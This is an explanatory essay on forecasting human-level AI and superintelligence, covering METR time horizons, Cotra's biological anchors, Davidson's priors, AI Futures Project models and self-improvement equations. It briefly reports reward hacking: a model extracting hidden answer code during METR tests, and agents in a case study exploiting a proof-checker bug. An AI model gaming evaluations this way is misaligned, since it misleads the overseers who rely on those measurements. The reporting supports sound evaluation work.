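METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to measure. The human times also come from people who are new to each project. Someone who already knows the codebase might finish up to ten times faster, according to one estimate that Naam reports. A tenfold correction adds 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one.

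Results outside software are less certain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and general computer use, although much of the data was less robust than in the original study. METR found similar exponential trends but time horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's time horizon in an occupation were a thousandth of its horizon in software, and both doubled every four months, the occupation would lag by more than three years, which is short compared with the thirty years to the 2050s. But this assumes that AI improves as quickly in that occupation as in software, and developers have found it much easier to train AI on work that a computer can check.

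There are also too few tasks long enough to test the best models. Most of the tasks used to measure the original horizon took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra doubted that her colleagues could build enough long tasks to measure AI through the end of the year. She guessed that the horizon on METR's kind of software task would be over 100 hours by the end of 2026. She noted that in February agents had carried out, imperfectly, a project that would take people months, which was better than their measured horizon suggested. This is some evidence that the measure can underestimate AI as well as overestimate it.

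Cheating makes the most recent measurements harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating.

In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tried to address some of these problems by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models did worse where the work required judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people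 at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside AI companies provides the strongest evidence against taking the horizons at face value. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80% success. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks and the ECI were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam concedes that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. But he argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

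OpenAI's published success rates suggest that the growth in AI's time horizon depends on the success rate chosen. iXBT reports that between March and the autumn, the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that take four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling roughly every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The calculation uses just two points for each date, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed the kinds of task they hand over. Even so, the calculation shows how AI could improve quickly on hard tasks while remaining unreliable on easy ones. If so, METR's observation that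 the 50% and 80% trends move together might not hold for real work.

Even so, usage is rising quickly. The median OpenAI researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day in October at public prices, up from $1,500 in September. But this measures how much AI the company uses, not what the work is worth. Agents' success rates still varied widely by task, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Staff also said people had come up with most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models.

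*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tested models in fields such as law, finance and chip design. The best model scored 12%. The test was designed to be difficult, but scores may not stay low for long. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. Even a high score in a year or two would be weak evidence that AI could do these jobs, because the test has to leave out much of what makes them difficult.

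### How far ahead the trends are informative

METR fitted several curves to its data from 2019 to early 2025. An exponential curve fitted far better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. An S-shaped curve also fitted poorly because METR saw no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so past data can't show where growth will level off.

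A slowdown in spending would probably slow gains in capability too. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute kept lengthening the time horizon by the same factor. If growth in effective compute then fell from tenfold to fourfold a year, a four-month doubling time would stretch to nearly seven months, and a seven-month doubling time to nearly twelve. AI's contribution to its own development could counteract this, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) judged that AI was probably already speeding up progress at the company.

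Even if nothing disturbs the trend, a small disagreement about the doubling time soon becomes a large one about capability.

| Years ahead | Growth in horizon, doubling every 4 months | Growth in horizon, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8× | 3.3× |
| 3 | 512× | 35× |
| 5 | about 33,000× | 380× |
| 10 | about 1 billion× | about 145,000× |

Extrapolation is most useful for about two or three years ahead for forecasting what AI will be able to do on well-defined software tasks. Starting from 12-hour tasks in February 2026, the faster rate implies that by early 2031 AI could complete a task that would take one person about 200 working years, while the slower rate implies a task of just over two years. METR could not time a person on the longer task, so by then the measure would need a different definition. For effective compute, extrapolation may be informative for about five years,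 until spending approaches the limits of the world economy. It is of very little use for forecasting the 2040s or 2050s, except to show that today's growth in spending will have ended long before then.

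## Models that put a date on human-level AI

A trend in computing power or time horizons gives a date for human-level AI only once someone decides what level would be enough. Forecasters have handled this in very different ways. Ajeya Cotra based her threshold on biology. Tom Davidson used no threshold and reasoned from how long people have been trying to build human-level AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts with the work of software engineers and forecasts from there to superintelligence.

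### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train a model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and used it to estimate how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020:

Training operations = *F* × *H* × *KP*^*α*

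*F* is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra put *F* at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. *KP*^*α* is the number of training examples, which grows with *P*, the number of adjustable values in the network. She estimated the constants *K* and *α* from existing networks.

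*H*, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Guessing the next word gives feedback almost at once, while a research project may run for years before anyone knows whether it went well. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore split the estimate into three bands and added three other comparisons with biology. Epoch AI lists the medians and the weight she gave to each.

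| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
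| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm.

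She then forecast how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She compared the affordable computation with the computation required in each year, and estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

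Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, considered this method the best available but warned that computing power might not be the main obstacle. Developers also need a training process that lets an AI attempt the key task an enormous number of times, which could be prohibitively difficult to set up for a task like original science.

Within two years of her original forecast, Cotra raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040 (*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra, 2022). Her main reason was that she no longer thought it would take a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon build the rest. Part of the shift therefore comes from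 a change in what she was forecasting. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed.

A larger error, found later, was that Cotra underestimated the growth in effective compute. She assumed it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices were close, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they became roughly three times as efficient each year. Her figure rested mainly on one study of image-recognition models, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 result halved every 16 months, a slower rate than Genewein and colleagues give. Cotra assumed an even slower rate because she suspected that progress towards a general model would be slower than progress on a narrow benchmark.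 She wrote at the time that she had studied this part of the forecast least.

By a rough calculation, the growth rate of effective compute changes the date more than the horizon length does. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, so reaching the medium-horizon anchor means multiplying effective compute by 300 billion. That takes 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, until 2041, and 11 years at 10.7-fold, until 2031. Switching to the short or the long horizon moves the date by four or five years at the slower rate and by about two and a half at the faster one. Cotra's median was later than 2041 because growth in spending eventually slows in her model and because she puts 40% of her weight on larger compute requirements.

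Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model added AI's contribution to AI research. The writer John Crox reran it with Epoch AI's newer growth figures, and the date moved from 2043 to 2030. The rerun corrects the growth rate but leaves the anchors as uncertain as before. At growth of 10.7-fold a year, developers would have passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025 without producing transformative AI. That counts against Cotra's lowest estimate of the compute required but is little evidence about the others. A date near 2030 also depends on effective compute growing at its recent rate until about the time when spending reaches the limits of the world economy.

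### Counting the years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) set aside everything known about how AI works. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had yet built AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

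The simplest way to turn this into a probability is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose each year brings the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance is equally likely at the start. After *n* failures, the chance of failing again next year is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For several years in a row these fractions multiply, and almost everything cancels:

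(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After *n* failed years, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). With 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020 and 16 years to go until 2036, the chance is 16/81, or about 20%.

The starting date makes a large difference. Counting from 1800, at the industrial revolution, gives 220 failures and a result of 7%, while counting from 2000, around when computers as powerful as a brain became affordable, gives only 20 failures and a result of 43%.

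Davidson thought Laplace's rule was badly wrong for a project like AGI. It gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. He replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, 1/*X*. In his preferred version, after *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + *X* − 1).

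| Chance of AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | Counting from 1800 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chance 1/2 (Laplace) | 7% | 20% | 43% |
| First-year chance 1/100 | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| First-year chance 1/300 | 3% | 4% | 5% |

The starting date has little effect on the result when the first-year chance is low. The first-year chance has the largest effect, but Davidson had only loose evidence for it. He looked at how long other ambitious but feasible research efforts had taken (the median of his 11 examples was 75 years) and at how often a technology transforms work and society. From these he chose a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

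Counting years doesn't account for the growth of AI research. If each 1% increase in total research effort counts as an attempt at AGI, instead of each year, the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If the attempts are increases in the computation used to train the largest models, it rises to 15%, because Davidson expected computation to grow so fast that many attempts would fit into a few years. He combined these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

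With 70 years of failure since 1956, the formula gives a 7.5% chance of AGI between 2026 and 2056 if the first-year chance was 1/300, and 15% if it was 1/100. Counting effort or computation instead of years would give higher probabilities. The 7.5% and 15% figures are far below what the surveys imply, mainly because the method excludes evidence of how close AI already is. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. Today it probably makes them too low. He intended the result as a starting point for people to revise with other evidence, and it shows that decades of past failure are only a weak reason to expect AGI to take decades more.

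### Dating the automated coder

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes a race between the United States and China towards superintelligence. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. But the group's forecasting model at the time put its main coding milestone later, in December 2028, and Lifland's own median was later still, in 2030, because he expected the model to contain errors.

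In December 2025 the group replaced that model with the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which divides progress into three stages: AI automates coding, then the judgement needed to choose good experiments ("research taste"), and then sets off an intelligence explosion. The first stage ends with the "automated coder", which an AI company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

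The original method for dating this milestone used METR's time horizons. The forecasters estimated how long a horizon an automated coder would need, how much effective compute would produce that horizon, and when the leading company would have that much compute. They also had to decide whether each doubling would take as long as the last or less time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The table applies this illustrative speed-up to the 12-hour horizon of February 2026.

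| Horizon an automated coder needs | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | mid-2027 | early 2027 |
| One working year | mid-2028 | late 2027 |
| 100 working years | late 2030 | late 2028 |

The past data can't show whether the time horizon is growing exponentially or faster than that. Fewer than eight doublings separate GPT-4 from the 12-hour horizon, which is very little data for fitting an accelerating trend. METR's own analysis of the data up to early 2025 favoured a plain exponential. Growth has been faster since 2024, but Astral Codex Ten treats that as a one-time speed-up that came with models using more computation per answer. If so, there is no reason to expect each further doubling to be quicker than the last.

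The AI Futures Project now accepts much of this criticism. In its August 2026 update, it called the weaknesses of the time-horizon method "huge". It conceded that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that disagreement about acceleration can produce vastly different predictions. It kept the method, but added two others and gave the most weight to one based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

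The simple version of this method assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially, where *u* is how many times as fast programmers work with AI as without it. Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is now 2, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a *u* of 20. On these estimates, *u* − 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

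| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required speed-up of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| *u* − 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| *u* − 1 doubles every 10 months | February 2030 |
| Speed-up today of 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today of 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |

The required speed-up, which replaces the required time horizon, now changes the forecast date by only a few months. The doubling time and today's speed-up matter much more, and the evidence for both is thin. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR believes these are too low because enthusiastic AI users were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later. These surveys are the main evidence for a doubling time of 3.5 months, which already includes a correction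 for an unusually strong model. The two survey figures aren't fully comparable, because the earlier one is a median among heavy users and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

A reader of the update raised the more basic objection that evidence of AI speeding up human programmers is not evidence that it can work without them. If AI did 95% of a programmer's work instantly and a person did the rest at the usual pace, the work would go twenty times as fast, but it would still stop without the person. The project's full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That is reasonable over thirty years, but the date depends on when AI can do the last few tasks, and a smooth curve through today's speed-ups gives little indication of when that will be.

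The third method relates the leading AI company's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score. The forecasters guess what a company's revenue would be when it first had an automated coder, and estimate that revenue is currently growing five- to sevenfold a year. Two years at that pace would multiply revenue by 25 to 49.

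All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in them. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The methods also share a forecast of effective compute, so an unexpected slowdown in computing power would delay all three dates. Sarma and colleagues argue that influential models of this kind need independent stress-testing comparable to that of climate models.

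### From automated coding to superintelligence

The group's next milestone after the automated coder is an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, followed by superintelligence. How long this takes depends mainly on how quickly AI improves at choosing which experiments to run, since faster coding alone doesn't supply good ideas or more computing power. Lifland made his assumptions about this slightly more optimistic in August, after early results from the evaluation group P-Zero Research. But the model also changed in August to include the time needed to retrain an AI before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes a very rapid jump to superintelligence less likely.

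Forecasts for the automated coder have moved both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The first reason it lists is the switch to METR's newer set of tasks, on which horizons had grown faster. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August, AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again and judged that progress since *AI 2027* had run at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

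Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster at the project, published his first forecast in August. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He then capped the delay between an automated coder and expert-level AI at two years in a quarter of his simulations, five years in another quarter and ten years in another, and left it uncapped in the rest. He added the caps because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design and production of chips. Together, the caps and his lowered figures imply at least a 55% chance of expert-level AI by January 2040.

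Since August, all of these forecasts have been conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies deliberately slowing it down. The group admits it was unclear about this before, and that some of its forecasters were already assuming it. Any real chance of a slowdown would make the unconditional dates later.

The project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is tied to policy recommendations, and research for it led the group to model the effects of government limits on computing power for AI. The year in the title is about a decade later than the group's median dates for the automated coder. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, argues that the scenario's economic case is weak even for readers who accept its technological one, and that one plainly absurd premise is reason enough to distrust the whole. That goes too far for the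 dates, which come from a separate model and could be right even if the scenario is quite wrong about what superintelligence would do to the economy. But the revenue method for the dates does assume that customers will keep paying several times more for AI each year.

The group's model also gives some probability to much later dates. The AI Futures Project says this is partly because computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly in later years. If the automated coder requires 100 times as much effective compute as the forecasters expect, it would arrive about two years later at today's tenfold annual growth, or more than three years later if growth fell to fourfold a year once spending levelled off. Halstead's forecast gives a 20% chance that there will be no automated coder by 2035, even if nobody tries to slow AI down.

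## From human-level AI to superintelligence

In the AI Futures Project's model, AI advances from expert level to superintelligence by taking over the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) found that Good's term became shared vocabulary, unlike most others coined for this process.

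Good's argument gives a reason to expect improvement to continue, but not to expect it to speed up. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines could keep improving forever without getting more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires each gain in ability to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one. Good also started with a machine already far beyond any human, so he didn't explain how AI would get from human level to that point.

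### Four routes and their frictions

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all operate at once. They list seven frictions for the routes as a group, though some clearly matter more on one route than on another. They leave open how large each friction is.

Scaling, which means continuing to increase computing power, data and model size, is the only route with a historical record to extrapolate. More computing power would bring more intelligence if intelligence is a kind of search, though exhaustive search fails even in chess, where strong programs depend on good judgement about which moves to examine. Scaling can also mean running more copies of the same system. Suppose developers could run 1,000 copies of the first AGI at human speed. Doing the work of 50,000 people in a tenth of the time, roughly the standard that Genewein and colleagues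 set for superintelligence, would then take 500 times as much effective compute. That is less than three years of growth at tenfold a year, or four and a half at fourfold. But their standard refers to experts, and the first AGI on their definition is only as capable as the median person, so the real requirement would probably be higher. The main constraints on scaling are data, money, electricity and chips.

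New paradigms are much harder to forecast, because nobody can say when someone will invent one. Today's models do nearly all their learning before release, and researchers broadly agree that this won't be enough even for AGI. Many are working on models that keep learning as they are used, which would extend the current approach. A new paradigm might instead replace the basic design of the networks or the type of chip they run on.

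This route matters most if the current approach hits what Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's co-authors, calls the abstraction barrier. AI trained on human writing may only be able to recombine human concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but with only pre-Newtonian science. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. The thought experiment is less decisive than it sounds, because scholars of that period couldn't have derived the theory from their libraries either. People reached it through centuries of observation and experiment. An AI that had to do the same would be limited by the speed of its experiments, however fast it could think.

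Collectives of AI agents could become superintelligent even if no single agent did, much as a research institute solves problems that no one scientist could. AI organisations would have some advantages over human ones, because agents can copy themselves and share what they learn directly, and an AI chief executive could talk to every worker at once. But human organisations benefit from employing people with different skills, and copies of one model may be too similar to provide that benefit.

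Large groups of agents also need reliable evaluation, because adding agents under a weak evaluator may produce more cheating instead of more research. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

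In recursive improvement, the route closest to Good's argument, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. It can work through better code and chip designs, better data, or specialisation among agents. AlphaZero, for example, improved through data, reaching superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games, with no change to its design. Evaluation is a serious difficulty here too, because a system can't reliably improve what nobody can measure, and people may be unable to judge superhuman work.

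The other main friction is that research gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues think this may matter little once AI can do research. The chip industry took decades to increase its number of researchers 18-fold. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same cost after about 15 months. The extra researchers would supply only the thinking, and the experiments would still have to be run. A deliberate slowdown by governments or companies would affect all four routes, unless competition between countries prevented it.

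### The equation for self-improvement

Economists and computer scientists often model the feedback with one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

*A* is AI capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising, *k* is a constant that sets the pace, and *r* is the strength of the feedback. When *r* is 1, capability grows exponentially. When *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as capability rises. When *r* is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and *A* becomes infinite within a finite time (a finite-time singularity).

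The value of *r* comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how people have adapted it to AI. Jones's equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

where *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is its productivity. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5. The exponent *β* allows for ideas getting harder to find. With *L* fixed, a positive *β* means that the growth rate of *A* falls as *A* rises.

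Now let AI do the research. If *A* measures how efficiently AI turns computing power into research, and *C* is the computing power available, then the supply of AI labour is *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

If *C* is constant, this becomes the first equation, with *k* = *δC*^*λ* and *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress then accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if the extra AI labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of the next.

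If *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, then *r* = 1.2. Each time *A* doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 and the harder ideas multiply it by 0.76, for a net increase of 15%. Each doubling therefore takes 87% as long as the last. If *A* and *k* both start at 1 and time is in years, the solution is *A* = (1 − 0.2*t*)^(−5). The first doubling takes just under eight months, and infinitely many more follow before year 5, when *A* becomes infinite. If *r* is 0.8 instead, the solution is *A* = (1 + 0.2*t*)^5, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

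| Years from the start | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 | 30 | 134 | about 310 million |
| 10 | 243 | about 22,000 | no value |

The year 5 figures depend on setting *k* to 1, so they aren't a forecast. The three columns are also close together after one year, so it would be hard to tell from early data which one AI was following.

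Ord points out that *A* in this derivation measures the efficiency of AI, not its intelligence, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour with no change in its quality. He considers this something of a lower bound, because developers could also use some of that labour to make the AI more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Efficiency has no natural unit, so researchers can't estimate *λ* and *β* separately. They estimate the ratio *λ*/*β*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A ratio above 1 means that *r* is above 1. But the ratio doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. Both *λ* = 0.6 with *β* = 0.4 and *λ* = 0.3 with *β* = 0.2 give a ratio of 1.5, but with *k* still set to 1, the singularity would come after five years in the first case and ten in the second.

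*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares its estimate with those of four teams: Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson; Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho; and Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Based on | Central ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | How fast efficiency doubles compared with research input | none given | 1–4 |
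| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central values are slightly above 1, but only the language-model estimate's range lies entirely above 1. The estimates aren't fully independent, since Davidson and Ho each contributed to more than one. They also come from a period when computing power grew along with the number of researchers. If some of the progress came from more computing power for experiments, crediting all of it to research effort makes the ratio too high for a loop in which computing power stays fixed.

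### Whether experiments would stop the loop

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. If developers had a million AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of the new researchers might have to wait to test their ideas. How much this would limit research depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, between research labour and computing power. If the two are equally important at the start, and labour then becomes unlimited while computing power stays fixed, research output can rise by at most a factor of 2^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)) when *σ* is below 1.

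| Elasticity of substitution | Most that unlimited AI labour could multiply research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 3 |
| 0.83 | about 30 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the relationship, and according to Tadepalli, the results range from inputs that can't replace each other at all to inputs that replace each other easily. On these estimates, the loop could stop immediately, continue with experiments hardly slowing it down, or fall anywhere in between. The sample is also small, since it covers only four companies over a decade.

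Better AI researchers might get more from the same chips by choosing their experiments well, and with more efficient algorithms, many experiments would need less computing power. But some ideas can only be shown to work in very large training runs, which keep getting larger. The economy could also supply more computing power if AI raised output and some of the proceeds paid for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this feedback from output to research in a simple simulation and get a singularity within six years of fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors.

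### Acceleration without a singularity

In the standard equation, growth is faster than exponential whenever *r* is above 1, and it always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. If d*A*/d*t* equals *A* log *A*, for instance, growth is faster than any exponential, but *A* stays finite at every date. That could happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as their number grew.

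Ord's more important point is that improvement comes in rounds, because developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help to build the next one. He calls the length of one round the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* can't reach infinity by that date, however large the improvements become.

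If improvements take effect only once every three months, capability in the example with *r* = 1.2 grows 2.6-fold in the first year, 12-fold in the fifth and 42-fold in the sixth, reaching about 100,000 by the end of the sixth year. Growth still accelerates, but capability stays finite at year 5.

A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Generations lasting a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on don't shrink quickly enough, because their total length grows without limit. If the first generation lasts a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. Capability could then become infinite by the end of the second year even if every generation added the same fixed amount. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985.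 If AI researchers took over the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling took two years, the second one year, and so on, the singularity would come after four years.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time each round of AI improvement takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick rounds improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements to make if the slower ones made no progress. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortened the rounds, continue exponentially at a much faster rate once they could get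 no shorter, and finally level off.

This makes the singularity a poor test of whether AI progress would be dramatic. If AI only made research ten times as fast, developers would still make a decade of progress every year. For forecasts to the 2050s, the minimum length of a round of improvement and the number of rounds possible before progress levels off may matter more than whether *r* is above 1. Ord also concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out a coming singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

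### Efficiency and capability

The standard equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one outstanding researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It would mean that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. An explosion with fixed computing power and a fixed human staff needs enough of both. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do every task, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. With a share *a* of tasks automated and an elasticity of substitution *σ* between tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output by at most a factor of (1 − *a*)^(−1/(1−*σ*)).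 At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for *σ*, the limit is a factor of about 6 when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90%.

If AI learns new tasks but doesn't run more efficiently, computing power limits how much research output can grow, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. If those chips can do as much work as the human staff, automating more tasks can at most double total research output.

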